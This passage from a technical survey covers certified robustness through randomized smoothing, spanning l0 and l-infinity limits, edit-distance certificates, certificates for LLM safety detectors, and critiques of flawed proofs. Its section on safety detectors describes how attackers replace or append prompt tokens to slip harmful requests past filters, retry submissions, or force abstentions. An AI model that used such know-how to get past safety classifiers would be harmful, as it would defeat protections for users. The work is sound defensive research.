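Since the bound is the same, the improvement has other causes. At medium noise levels, most of it came from exact counting, which removes the safety margin for sampling error and gives the runner-up's share without extra work. At high noise levels, most of it came from better base classifiers. At the highest level tested, with γ about 6, roughly 92% of the noisy values carry no information about the original under either method. Splitting noise sets all of these to 0.5, which the network can easily learn to ignore, while uniform noise scatters them between about −5 and 6. The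 "missing" symbol in ablation has a similar advantage. Training a separate network to remove the noise first did not close the gap.

### Why l0 attacks fall outside the framework

No additive noise can hide an l0 change if values are unbounded, as was the case with PixelDP's Laplace and Gaussian noise. Once a coordinate has moved far enough, the shifted noise hardly overlaps with the original. With uniform noise, the overlap is zero once one coordinate has moved by 2γ. With Gaussian noise and a vote share of 0.99, moving one coordinate by 10σ lowers the guaranteed share to less than 10^(−13). The growth function over all attacks on a single coordinate therefore rises to 1, so the method cannot certify robustness to even one changed coordinate.

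If values lie between 0 and 1, an l1 radius still converts to an l0 radius, but the differential method can't use the l0 distance directly. The method divides an attack into small steps and adds up their lengths, which requires a distance that shrinks with the change. If an attacker changes five pixels, an image a tenth of the way from the original to the attacked one already differs from the original in all five, so its l0 distance is 5, not 0.5.

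The theory of Wulff crystals has a similar problem, since it assumes a convex set of attacks, and the attacks within a given l0 size don't generally form one. For example, changing only the first pixel and changing only the second both have l0 size 1, but their average changes both pixels and has size 2.

For colour values, Lee and colleagues' noise is equivalent to adding a random whole number and wrapping round from 255 to 0, so the noise distributions before and after a change still overlap however far the value moves. The growth function is also defined for this noise, but the differential method doesn't apply because it needs a derivative, which the noise's probabilities don't have.

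### The limit for l-infinity

After Cohen and colleagues' success with l2 attacks on ImageNet, many researchers hoped for equally useful l-infinity certificates. Yang and colleagues proved that no choice of noise can provide them if the certificate uses only the vote share. The theorem covers any smoothing scheme, including non-additive noise and noise that changes with the input. It makes two assumptions:

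- Robustness: if a class has a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at some input, it keeps at least half of the votes at every input within distance r, whatever the base classifier is.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, there is some base classifier whose vote shares at the two inputs differ by at least t.

The accuracy condition excludes noise so strong that the smoothed classifier gives nearly the same answer everywhere. If s/t is below a certain constant, then r is at most a constant times (s/t)^(1/4), divided by a number that depends on which distance is used. This number does not grow with the dimension d for l1 and l2, but it grows in proportion to √d for l-infinity.

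In the proof, smoothing is a map from inputs to probability distributions. The two conditions require nearby inputs to have similar distributions and distant inputs to have clearly different ones. In l-infinity distance, taking one step of length 1 along each of d coordinates, up or down at random, always ends at distance 1 from the start. But random steps between distributions typically lead to a distance of order √d. Any such map must therefore distort some l-infinity distances by about this factor.

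Gaussian noise already gives the l-infinity radius the best possible dependence on d. An l-infinity change of size r has an l2 length of at most r√d, so the l-infinity radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, where √d is about 388, σ = 1 and a vote share of p = 0.9 give a radius of 0.0033, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white.

Yang and colleagues call the accuracy condition very mild, but for l-infinity it is stronger than it looks, because two images at distance 1 can differ in a single colour value. Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d would give an l-infinity radius that does not shrink with the dimension. The theorem excludes this noise because it hides any change to one value, even though images that differ everywhere could remain distinguishable. In practice such noise may not help much, since it would be hundreds of times larger than the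 range from black to white and would leave a network very little information about the image.

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to overcome the limit. The first is to use more information about the base classifier than its vote share. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proposed a version of their divergence method that does this, but it is about 100 times slower than methods that use only the vote share. The second is to make better use of multiple classes. The theorem concerns two-class problems, and it is not clear whether an equally strong limit holds for problems with more classes. The theorem still applies to existing multi-class certificates, because they consider only the two leading classes and bound each one's share separately.

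## Why a new threat model usually needs a new derivation

Yang and colleagues looked for a general theory because "substantial effort was needed" to prove guarantees for each distance other than l2. Their theory made many separate proofs unnecessary, but l0 still needs its own. This may seem odd, since the Neyman-Pearson lemma holds for any noise and any pair of inputs. But the lemma settles only the order in which the worst-case classifier fills the constant-ratio regions. A complete certificate involves five more tasks:

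1. Choose noise under which the noisy copies of the clean and attacked inputs overlap.
2. Find the constant-ratio regions.
3. Compute each region's probability under both inputs.
4. Find the attacked input with the lowest guaranteed vote share.
5. Do the arithmetic so that rounding can never make the guarantee too large.

For Gaussian noise and l2 attacks, all five are easy. The noisy copies always overlap, the regions are flat slices, and the normal distribution gives their probabilities. All attacks of the same length have the same bound, and standard software computes Φ accurately. For l0, Lee and colleagues needed a counting formula for the regions, a relabelling argument for the worst attack, and exact integer arithmetic.

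### What the general frameworks leave to do

Chen and colleagues restate Lee and colleagues' greedy rule as a knapsack problem. Each noisy copy's weight is its probability under the clean input, and its value is its probability under the attacked input. The rule works for any noise, but for each new distribution someone must still group the copies by the ratio of these two probabilities and add up the probabilities in each group. Chen and colleagues use symmetry to find the worst attacked input, so the noise must also have a suitable symmetry.

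Laplace noise shows why the search for the worst input matters. If the attacker changes a single coordinate, the others cancel in the likelihood ratio, and a one-dimensional calculation gives the known radius. Chen and colleagues point out that this calculation does not prove the radius for an attacker who spreads the same l1 change over several coordinates, because the ratio then depends on all of them. Yang and colleagues' differential method covers such attacks.

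A certificate based on differential privacy does not need the regions. The definition of differential privacy covers every neighbouring input, and group privacy extends it to larger attacks, so PixelDP's condition requires no separate search for the worst input. But this requires a proof that the noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the distance used to measure the attack, and that proof must cover the worst case.

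Certificates based on divergence bounds similarly combine a general step with one specific to the noise and threat model. Zheng and colleagues divide the Rényi divergence by its order, α, and take the largest result over all α > 1. For Gaussian noise and an l2 attack of length r, this gives r²/(2σ²). The same condition turns the result into a certificate for every kind of noise. A bound of ε on this divergence also implies (ε + 2√(ε · ln(1/δ)), δ)-differential privacy, so a proof of the divergence bound also proves differential privacy. The reverse conversion works only when δ is zero. Both frameworks still require a bound on the difference between the noise distributions over the whole threat model.

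| Framework | What it provides | What remains for a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | A condition on the vote shares, and an extension to larger attacks | Noise, and a proof of its ε and δ |
| Divergences | A condition on the vote shares | Noise, and a bound on the divergence for every allowed attack |
| Level set method | Exact region probabilities | Noise with symmetric level sets, and a known worst direction |
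| Differential method | A radius from the fastest growth rate | The growth rate for each noise, and a distance that shrinks with the change |
| Knapsack formulation | The order of filling, for any noise | Noise, regions, probabilities and the worst input |

None of these frameworks guarantees sound arithmetic, although the differential method often gives a short formula that is easy to compute and check.

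### Insertions and deletions

If an attacker deletes the first letter of "banana", the result is "anana". Every remaining letter moves one place to the left, so all five positions now hold a different letter. The length has changed too, so l0 distance no longer applies. Edit distance, which can compare sequences of different lengths, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another.

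*RS-Del* certifies robustness under edit distance with noise that only deletes elements. It deletes each element independently with probability p_del and joins the remaining ones. The noise only has to give similar distributions of noisy copies for sequences that are a few edits apart, so it doesn't need to imitate the attack.

Although the deletions are independent, a noisy copy doesn't show which elements the noise deleted. Suppose the attacker turns "banana" into "bacana". The noise can produce the copy "na" in three ways from "banana" but one way from "bacana", so its likelihood ratio is 3. It can produce "ana" in four ways from "banana" and two from "bacana", a ratio of 2, and "aaa" in one way from each, a ratio of 1. These ratios depend on letters the attacker did not change, so those letters no longer cancel. For a long sequence, finding the regions would mean counting the ways to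 produce every possible copy from both inputs.

*RS-Del* therefore uses a looser bound. Its proof relies on a longest common subsequence of x and x′, which is a longest sequence you can get from both by deletions alone. For "banana" and "bacana", this is "baana". Let m be its length, and let n and n′ be the lengths of x and x′.

- Fix one way to reach the common subsequence from each input. Any further deletions then pair a deletion pattern for x with one for x′, and both patterns produce the same noisy copy.
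- To keep k elements, the noise must delete n − k from x and n′ − k from x′. The probability under x′ is therefore always p_del^(n′ − n) times the probability under x.
- The paired patterns have a total probability of p_del^(n − m) under x. At most 1 − p_del^(n − m) of the vote can come from other patterns, so the leading class gets at least p − 1 + p_del^(n − m) from the paired ones.
- Multiplying by the fixed factor gives a lower bound on the vote share at x′:

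p_del^(n′ − n) · (p − 1 + p_del^(n − m)).

For r substitutions, the original and edited inputs have equal lengths and the bound is p − 1 + p_del^r, the same as for ablation that hides each element with probability p_del. No other mix of r edits gives a smaller bound, so this formula covers any r edits. The guarantee is stronger against attackers who can only insert or only delete. The table uses p_del = 0.995, a vote share of 0.9 and two classes.

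| Attacker's edits | Guaranteed vote share after r edits | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − p)/p_del^r | 321 |
| Insertions only | p · p_del^r | 117 |
| Any mixture | p − 1 + p_del^r | 101 |

The bound is loose because it counts some safe votes as lost. For example, the noise can reduce "banana" to "na" by keeping the first "n", which is not part of the common subsequence with "bacana". The bound counts this vote as lost, although "bacana" can also be reduced to "na" and the base classifier must give "na" the same answer whichever word it came from.

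The difficulty comes from the order of the elements. A point cloud, such as the output of a 3D scanner, is an unordered set of points in space, so the edit distance between two clouds depends only on how many points each has and how many they share. *RS-Del* notes that this simpler structure allowed earlier researchers to obtain a tight Neyman-Pearson certificate for point clouds.

The main experiments use MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. On the Sleipnir2 dataset, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%. Certified accuracy was 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. For comparison, 83% of the matches found by a widely used set of malware-detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. When bytes were deleted at the same rate that ablation hid them, deletion gave higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though ablation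 covers only substitutions.

The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and at this deletion rate even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 138. At rates of 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%, the medians were 6, 13, 22 and 68, the largest values the formula allows. A more stable network would therefore not have raised these medians, and only a higher deletion rate or a sharper proof could. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. On a second dataset, VTFeed, accuracy had already fallen from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

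A defender can also require fewer votes for a "malicious" verdict, since attackers rarely gain from making harmless programs look harmful. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same overall accuracy. Under the formula, a radius that large is possible only if about 5% of the votes are enough.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate does not suit texts of very different lengths. Deleting 90% of a 1,000-word review leaves about 100 words, but deleting 90% of a 20-word message leaves about two. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with length so that long texts keep roughly the same number of tokens on average. It also sets a minimum rate so that short texts can still receive a certificate.

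This change required a new proof. An attacker who inserts or deletes tokens now also changes the deletion rate, so paired deletion patterns no longer differ by a fixed factor. If the rate is ψ at x and ψ′ at x′, each additional token that a pattern keeps multiplies the factor by

ψ(1 − ψ′) / (ψ′(1 − ψ)).

Huang and colleagues therefore group the patterns by how many tokens each pattern keeps. The binomial distribution gives each group's probability, and they fill the groups greedily in order of this factor. Several patterns can still produce the same copy, so these groups are not true constant-ratio regions, and the bound is valid but not necessarily tight. Because each group contains a whole number of patterns, they round down when filling the last group, which can only weaken the guarantee.

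Because the rate depends only on length, the bound is the same for all attacked texts with the same numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Certification therefore only has to check each combination of these numbers, and there are 5,151 combinations for 100 edits. If the rate depended on the words themselves, the same bounds would hold, but certification would require an exhaustive search over attacked texts.

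Huang and colleagues tested the method with the language model RoBERTa on sentiment analysis and on detecting spam and unreliable news. Compared with a fixed deletion rate and with masking, it increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts.

They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This increase mostly reflects how quickly the number of possible texts grows with each edit allowed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred tokens, each additional edit multiplies that number by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to about five more edits.

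### Text and images attacked together

Some memes are harmful only because of how the caption and picture combine, so a safety filter has to judge them together. An attacker may change a few tokens in the caption and also shift every pixel slightly. Separate certificates exist for each kind of change, but they don't cover an attack that combines the two.

For example, suppose an input consists of one bit, which the noise leaves unchanged with probability 0.8, and an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The vote share is 0.9. The bit's certificate requires a vote share of 0.875, so changing only the bit can't change the answer. Moving only the image by less than 1.28σ can't change it either. But if the attacker changes the bit and moves the image by 1.28σ, the guaranteed vote share falls to about 0.27. When the bit may change, the answer is guaranteed only for image changes below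 0.32σ.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* gives the exact joint bound. It multiplies the likelihood ratios for the text and the image. For a given text change, let wᵢ be the probability of text region i under the clean text. Let γᵢ be its probability under the attacked text divided by wᵢ, which is the inverse of the likelihood ratio used so far. The worst-case classifier assigns the leading class to every noisy copy whose combined inverse ratio is below a single cutoff t. If the image moves by an l2 distance of r, the leading class's share at the clean input is

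F(t) = sum over i of wᵢ · Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · ln(t/γᵢ) ).

F rises continuously with t, so exactly one cutoff gives F(t) = p, and bisection can find it. The guaranteed share at the attacked input is F(t) at that cutoff, with each wᵢ replaced by the region's probability under the attacked text and r/σ subtracted inside Φ. The example has two text regions, with wᵢ of 0.8 and 0.2 and γᵢ of 1/4 and 4.

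A larger image change never raises the guarantee, so the defender only needs to check the largest allowed r. The defender repeats the search for each text change the attacker may make. If the noise treats all tokens alike, one representative change for each number of changed tokens is enough. The search can safely stop just below the true cutoff, because a slightly lower cutoff only makes the guarantee slightly smaller.

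The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for text and images, on 400 memes. The filter classified each caption and each picture as safe on its own but their combination as unsafe. The attacker could append tokens to the text and alter the image. The table gives averages for the 100 memes on which at least one method certified something.

| Certificate | Image radius (l2) | Appended tokens |
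|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76, with one appended token allowed | 3.07 |

Joint protection weakened the certificate only slightly here, but weakened it more when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text. In that case, the average number of certified token changes fell from 1.02 for text alone to 0.33 for the joint certificate.

The large image radii depend on a very low threshold. The filter blocks an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. With σ = 1 and a vote share of one half, this threshold alone gives an image radius of 3.9, while majority voting would certify nothing. A lower threshold can also make the filter block more harmless inputs.

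Certifying one example took about 500 seconds, compared with 156 for the image-only certificate. The joint calculation took less than one second of that, and running the model took the rest. The method also works for tables with numerical and categorical fields. On the Adult census data, certified accuracy was above 30% at an l2 radius of 1.9 when the attacker could change only the numbers. When the attacker could also change two categories, the method certified no examples beyond a radius of 0.75.

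### Reusing an old certificate inside a new one

According to *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, all earlier approaches had to "derive certificates from scratch" for each new threat model. It proposes a way to reuse them. The attacker in its image experiments may change at most r pixels, by a limited total l2 amount. The defender adds noise to each pixel with probability s and marks the noisy pixels, so copies of the two inputs can coincide only in the fraction s^r of cases where every changed pixel is noisy. With Δ = 1 − s^r, the certificate takes three steps:

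- Convert the vote share p to (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ).
- Apply the existing certificate for the added noise to the converted share.
- Multiply the resulting bound by 1 − Δ.

For example, let s = 0.85, r = 3 and p = 0.95. Then Δ is about 0.386, and the converted share is 0.919. With Gaussian noise, the certificate covers three changed pixels with a total l2 change of up to 0.50σ. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the same vote share covers an l2 change of up to 1.64σ across any number of pixels. The new scheme therefore helps only if leaving some pixels clean raises the vote share enough or lets the defender use a larger σ.

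In tests on CIFAR-10 images and the Cora-ML citation network, the scheme gave better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than either noise on the whole input or ablation. The advantage was largest when the attacker could change a few pixels or papers by a large amount. The scheme also has a fixed limit on r, because s^r must be above one half. With s = 0.85, the certificate can't cover more than four pixels, however small the changes.

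The three steps work with any added noise that is independent across coordinates, and they add almost no overhead. Later researchers can skip one kind of derivation, although reusing the steps required a new theorem.

### Attacks that existing certificates already cover

Some new threat models don't need a new proof. A certificate for one distance, such as l2, can be converted to a certificate for another, such as l0, but the resulting radius is smaller.

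For distances beyond l2, converting a Gaussian l2 certificate can give a radius close to the best possible. One example is the l4 distance, which is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the differences. An attack of l4 size r has an l2 length of at most r · d^(1/4), where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet photograph, d^(1/4) is about 20, so a Gaussian radius of 1.28 becomes an l4 radius of about 0.065. Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers distances between l2 and l-infinity, and under its assumptions no other noise can improve how the radius depends on d. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their divergence measure. For l-infinity attacks, the size of the Gaussian noise exceeds their lower limit for any additive noise by a factor that grows only as √(log d). The factor grows as √d for the Exponential mechanism, another standard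 privacy method.

Lee and colleagues' certificate also applies directly to any sequence of fixed length. The thresholds for ImageNet also hold for overwritten bytes in a program, because a byte has 256 possible values, like a colour value in an image, and the sequence length cancels out of the calculation. For words, only the number of possible values changes.

The input length must stay fixed, however. To handle text that an attacker appends to a prompt, Chen and colleagues add padding to the prompt and smooth the padded region. Their certificate covers a number of replaced tokens within that region, but not appended text of arbitrary length.

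The existing theory also covers separate budgets for edges and words, because Bojchevski and colleagues' method multiplies the regions. The example with one bit and an image shows that the defender must combine the regions rather than the finished certificates.

### Are the derivations routine?

One could object that a single lemma underlies all these certificates, so each new derivation is routine. Chen and colleagues' work partly supports this, since one greedy rule reproduces the Gaussian certificate and also covers masking and random replacement of tokens. Even the *RS-Del* bound for mixed edits has a short proof. Suppose the noise makes the same deletion decision in both sequences for each element they share and for each substituted pair. With probability p_del^r, it deletes everything the attacker edited and leaves the two noisy copies identical, so no vote share can differ by more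 than 1 − p_del^r. This is essentially Levine and Feizi's argument for ablation.

But the short proof gives the weakest of the three edit-distance guarantees. In the example with 99.5% deletion, it certifies 101 deletions, while the proof that pairs deletion patterns certifies 321. Neither proof gives the best possible bound. *RS-Del* describes the exact calculation as seemingly "insurmountable" because of the geometry of edit distance. The lemma also determines how to fill the regions here, but nobody has found a practical way to count them.

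Counting was also the slow step for l0 certificates until Bojchevski and colleagues cancelled the coordinates that the perturbation leaves unchanged. Skipping the derivation can cause a worse problem than slow counting. Lai and colleagues reused an existing formula for their vote filter, and the resulting certificates were invalid.

Existing certificates carry over most easily when the clean and attacked inputs line up coordinate by coordinate and all attacks of the same size are equivalent. Token replacement meets both conditions under Lee and colleagues' noise. Edit distance fails the first, and Laplace noise against l1 attacks fails the second. New proofs are probably needed less often than the literature suggests, since researchers have little reason to write a paper when an old formula is enough.

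## What the certificates guarantee on graphs and text

The old formula is enough for prompts to a language model as long as the number of tokens stays fixed. A tokenizer cuts the text into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its vocabulary number. The numbers are only labels, so token 4,017 is no closer to 4,018 than to 12. A prompt of 20 tokens is therefore a list of 20 categorical coordinates. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each coordinate has 50,257 possible values.

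Random substitution applies Lee and colleagues' noise to tokens instead of colour values, and random masking is ablation with a mask token as the "missing" symbol. Because the vocabulary is so large, the two require almost the same vote share. Changes are counted in tokens, and an extra space can make the tokenizer split the text differently, so one keystroke may count as several changes. It may also change the number of tokens, which puts the new prompt outside the guarantee.

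### A safety detector with a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, language models instructed to label a request as safe or unsafe. Before the detector reads a noisy copy, a second model tries to restore the original text. This step counts as part of the base classifier, as does Lai and colleagues' graph repair.

The evaluation used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, and a million noisy copies of each. The noise altered each token with probability 0.1. The table gives the mean certified radius in tokens, at 99% confidence for each request.

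| Detector | Masking | Random substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

With GPT-4o, the smoothed detector will still label a typical request unsafe even if an attacker replaces about two of its tokens with any others.

These radii depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector labels a request unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, the same threshold as in the hybrid filter for memes. Majority voting would certify nothing with this noise, because masking hides all r changed tokens with probability only 0.1^r. Even if every noisy copy of the original request looks unsafe, the guaranteed share of unsafe-looking copies is only 10% after one change and 1% after two.

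| Changed tokens | Probability that masking hides them all | Unsafe share required at the original request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99005 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.99905 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | Impossible |

Chen and colleagues recomputed the radii for higher thresholds. For random substitution, the mean radius over three of the detectors fell from 1.63 tokens to 0.79 at a threshold of 1%, and to zero at 10%. Heavier noise would allow a higher threshold, but it degrades short requests badly. Masking half of the tokens lowered the Llama-3 detector's mean radius from 1.82 to 0.94, even at the low threshold.

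The threshold comes from harmless prompts in MTBench, a set of ordinary chat questions. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt, and the detector labelled none of them unsafe. At 99% confidence, the true share of noisy copies it would label unsafe is therefore at most 0.0046%. On clean inputs, the detector made no mistakes on these calibration prompts, and the three detectors with published details caught all 50 harmful requests. But because the same harmless prompts were used to set the threshold, these figures don't independently estimate the false-alarm rate.

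The guarantee that a request keeps its label also applies only to harmful requests. By the same bound, changing one token of a harmless prompt could raise its unsafe share from zero to 90%.

### Keeping the start of the prompt fixed

Many attacks on language models add text to the end of a request. For these attacks, Chen and colleagues leave the first ten tokens unaltered, append 20 copies of a padding string, and apply noise to everything after the tenth token. They raise the noise level to 0.25 and keep the threshold and sample size the same. The Llama-3 detector then has a mean radius of 6.41 tokens under random substitution and 6.57 under masking.

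Much of this gain over the unrestricted radius of 1.54 comes from protecting ten tokens from changes. AdvBench requests are short, so those tokens often contain most of the harmful content, and they appear in every copy the detector receives. The guarantee does not cover changes to the protected tokens or long jailbreak prompts written by people. As before, it also excludes insertions, deletions and appended text of arbitrary length.

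The result is also close to the largest radius that the settings allow. At a noise level of 0.25, masking hides seven changed tokens with probability 0.25⁷, or 0.0061%, which is just above the threshold. For eight tokens the probability is 0.0015%, which is below it. Random substitution has the same limit of seven with a million copies. The limit is 4 at a noise level of 0.1 and 14 at 0.5, and the measured means under substitution were 3.72 and 11.47.

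If the noise replaces every token after the tenth, the radius becomes infinite because the attacker can no longer affect the text that reaches the detector. Chen and colleagues warn that this infinite radius is misleading. Appending "Do not answer this" to a harmful request can lead a reasonable reader to call it harmless, but this detector can't take the addition into account.

### The cost of running such a filter

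Computing Chen and colleagues' full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs. Certification happens once, on a test set, but using the filter daily would also take a lot of computation. The certificate guarantees only that the share of noisy copies labelled unsafe stays above 0.0046% under attack, so the filter must run on 100,000 noisy copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one unsafe label at that share.

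The simplest rule is to block a prompt as soon as one copy looks unsafe. The filter can then stop after a few runs on an obviously harmful request, but it needs all 100,000 to clear a harmless one. With that many runs, if even one in a million copies of a harmless prompt looks unsafe, the filter will wrongly block that prompt about one time in ten.

An attack at the edge of the certified radius has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. An attacker who can submit it 100 times, with new noise each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% chance per attempt is separate from the certificate's 1% failure probability, which comes from sampling.

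When a filter abstains, the system must still either block the prompt or let it through. If it lets uncertain prompts through, an attacker only has to force an abstention. Blocking them removes that attack but also denies access to some harmless users.

### Counting tokens and preserving meaning

A larger radius isn't always better for text. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens in each AdvBench request carry information the request needs to be harmful. If the number is three, a detector that judges meaning correctly can have a radius of at most two. These limits averaged 2.12 tokens, slightly above the certified radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o.

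When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for the Llama-3 detector, the mean radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the estimated limit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's ability to reconstruct a harmful-looking request from its context after the critical words are gone. The certificate is still valid, but part of the extra radius may cover harmless texts that the detector wrongly labels unsafe.

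For longer texts, the certified radius can instead fall well below the estimated limit. Repeating each request five times raised that limit to 14.60 tokens, because an attacker would have to alter every repetition. With a noise level of 0.25, the certified radius under random substitution rose only to 6.62, close to the same ceiling of seven.

The l0 distance also misranks many edits by how much they change a text's meaning. A paraphrase may replace nearly every token and keep the meaning, while changing "now" to "not" replaces one token and can reverse the meaning.

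### Smoothing over synonyms

Synonym lists are one way to make the threat model account for word meaning. Chen and colleagues describe an early example, SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which adds noise by replacing each word with a random choice from a list containing its synonyms and the word itself. As with masking, a noisy sentence is then either equally likely under the clean and attacked texts or impossible under one of them.

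Suppose every list has ten words, and the lists for a word and its replacement share eight. One swap can then change at most 20% of the votes, and three swaps at most 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses replacements from these lists. The lists for "thoughtful" and "dreadful" have no words in common, so the certificate gives no protection against that swap.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, state a broader guarantee, which covers any change to at most d words. Their method has four steps:

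- A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps only the most important ones.
- The noise masks some of the remaining words and fills the gaps with synonyms, mainly from the dictionary WordNet.
- A clustering algorithm groups the noisy sentences by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
- The base classifier votes on the sentences that are left, and a formula turns the votes into a radius.

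The proof follows Levine and Feizi's argument for ablation. It relies on the clean and attacked texts producing the same noisy sentence whenever the noise masks every word the attacker changed. This is true if the method fills each gap using only the visible words, but looking up a synonym requires the hidden word. If the original word was "thoughtful", the gap might become "considerate", but if the attacker changed that word to "dreadful", the gap might become "awful". The noisy sentences then differ even though the mask hid the change. The proof therefore doesn't cover arbitrary word changes for the synonym method that Wang and colleagues tested, though it could cover a swap between two words that always receive the same substitutes.

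The formula also multiplies Levine and Feizi's Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how often the prediction changes when a changed word stays visible. A valid certificate would need an upper limit on γ. Wang and colleagues instead set γ equal to the observed vote share, assuming that the classifier's answer doesn't depend on whether the changed words are visible. An attacker looks for words that break this assumption. With two classes, Δ = 0.3 and a vote share of 0.75, the formula leaves the leading class 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, which is above 0.5 and so enough for a certificate. But if the classifier changes its answer whenever a changed word is visible, the share can fall to 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

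The other two steps also add gaps. Discarding sentences outside the largest cluster has the same flaw as Lai and colleagues' vote filter, because the share among the remaining sentences isn't the share that the proof bounds. Because the words are ranked first, the radius counts changes to the shortened text. Changing one word in the full text could alter which words the model keeps, and so change several words in the shortened text.

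Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 1,000 noisy copies per example. The reported mean radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. With masking alone, the means were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. These figures may indicate how stable the model is under synonym changes, but they are not guarantees. Even with a valid proof, the 95% confidence level would allow up to 100 false certificates on average in 2,000 examples.

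### How far certified graphs fall short of their true robustness

The sparsity-aware certificates for graphs are sound, and recent evidence concerns how far they fall below the model's actual robustness. Researchers usually estimate this gap by attacking the model, and weak attacks make it look wider than it is.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that earlier tests overstated how robust graph networks are. Its search for harmful edge changes lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. In a test on single papers in the Cora-ML citation network, with up to ten changed edges per paper, the earlier attack failed on 16 papers and the new search on only two. Most of these experiments attacked graph networks without smoothing, so they don't measure the gap for a smoothed classifier.

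Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked the certificates of a smoothed graph network, changing edges so that fewer papers had a certificate against three deletions. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same, so measuring it on labelled papers would not reveal the tampering. When the attacker could change 5% of the edges around the target papers, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a model that ignores citations.

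This doesn't break any guarantee, because each remaining certificate is valid for the altered graph. But it matters for a system that acts only on certified predictions and sends the rest to human reviewers, because an attacker could overload the reviewers without changing any prediction.

Small radii can still help compare models. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) applies Bojchevski and colleagues' certificate to two networks on the Cora citation data. The network designed for robustness had higher certified accuracy at every radius when the attacker changed the papers' words. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes certified guarantees as sought-after but still limited in fraud detection, where opponents adapt to each defence.

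### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They note that the radius measures how far the input is from any input that would get a different answer. An attacked input can also have a large radius, so a certificate can't show whether an attack has happened. It also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a classifier that answers "dog" to every input would be certified too.

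This is correct, but it is an objection to using certificates as attack detectors. If the attacker stays within the radius, the clean and attacked inputs get the same answer, as Cullen and colleagues accept. To know how often that answer is right, a defender needs certified accuracy on labelled data similar to what the system will receive. Cullen and colleagues doubt that the usual image benchmarks are similar enough. They also point out that an attacker who knows the radius can avoid searching inside it, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

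Cullen and colleagues also argue that attackers don't have to respect the chosen distance. An l2 certificate doesn't rule out l-infinity attacks, and neither an l2 nor an l-infinity certificate covers a small rotation of the image. Similarly, a sparse certificate against any change to 16 pixels doesn't cover changing every pixel by one brightness step. No existing certificate covers everything an attacker might try, but part of the remedy is to certify against the attacks that matter, as with edit distance. Cullen and colleagues call for more of this work.

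They also consider current radii too small, because changes that people wouldn't notice often lie outside them. A small radius can still exclude a whole class of attacks. For a 20-token prompt, a radius of two rules out about 480 billion altered prompts, including those that no existing attack would find. How useful this is depends on how hard each change is for the attacker. A radius of two is a serious obstacle if every change means taking over another sensor, but a minor one for prompts, where replacing a third token takes almost no effort.

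Cullen and colleagues complain that papers rarely compare computing time, memory and parallelism across types of certificate, so users can't tell which one suits them. Smoothing runs the model many times, but the runs can happen in parallel and need only enough memory for the model itself. Methods that trace bounds through the network typically need a single pass, but that pass takes much more memory.

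Their broadest concern is that words like "certified" and "guaranteed" will lead users to neglect other protection. They consider two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and they answer that a false sense of security can cancel the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a tool for specialists, and they answer that other people in an organization will rely on the results without knowing the limits. They cite studies of how people understand privacy guarantees, but none of people who use robustness certificates, so the size of this effect is unknown. The errors in *CluCERT* and in the vote filter for graphs give the concern some support, since a user would have to check the proofs to find them.

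Attack tests alone can mislead, especially for randomized defences, because noise makes it hard for an attacker to tell which changes help. A search can therefore fail even when successful attacks exist. Chen and colleagues measured more than 60% robustness for smoothed detectors when the attacker could add 20 tokens, although that many can easily change what a request means. They also warn that the defence with the best score may be the one with the most noise.

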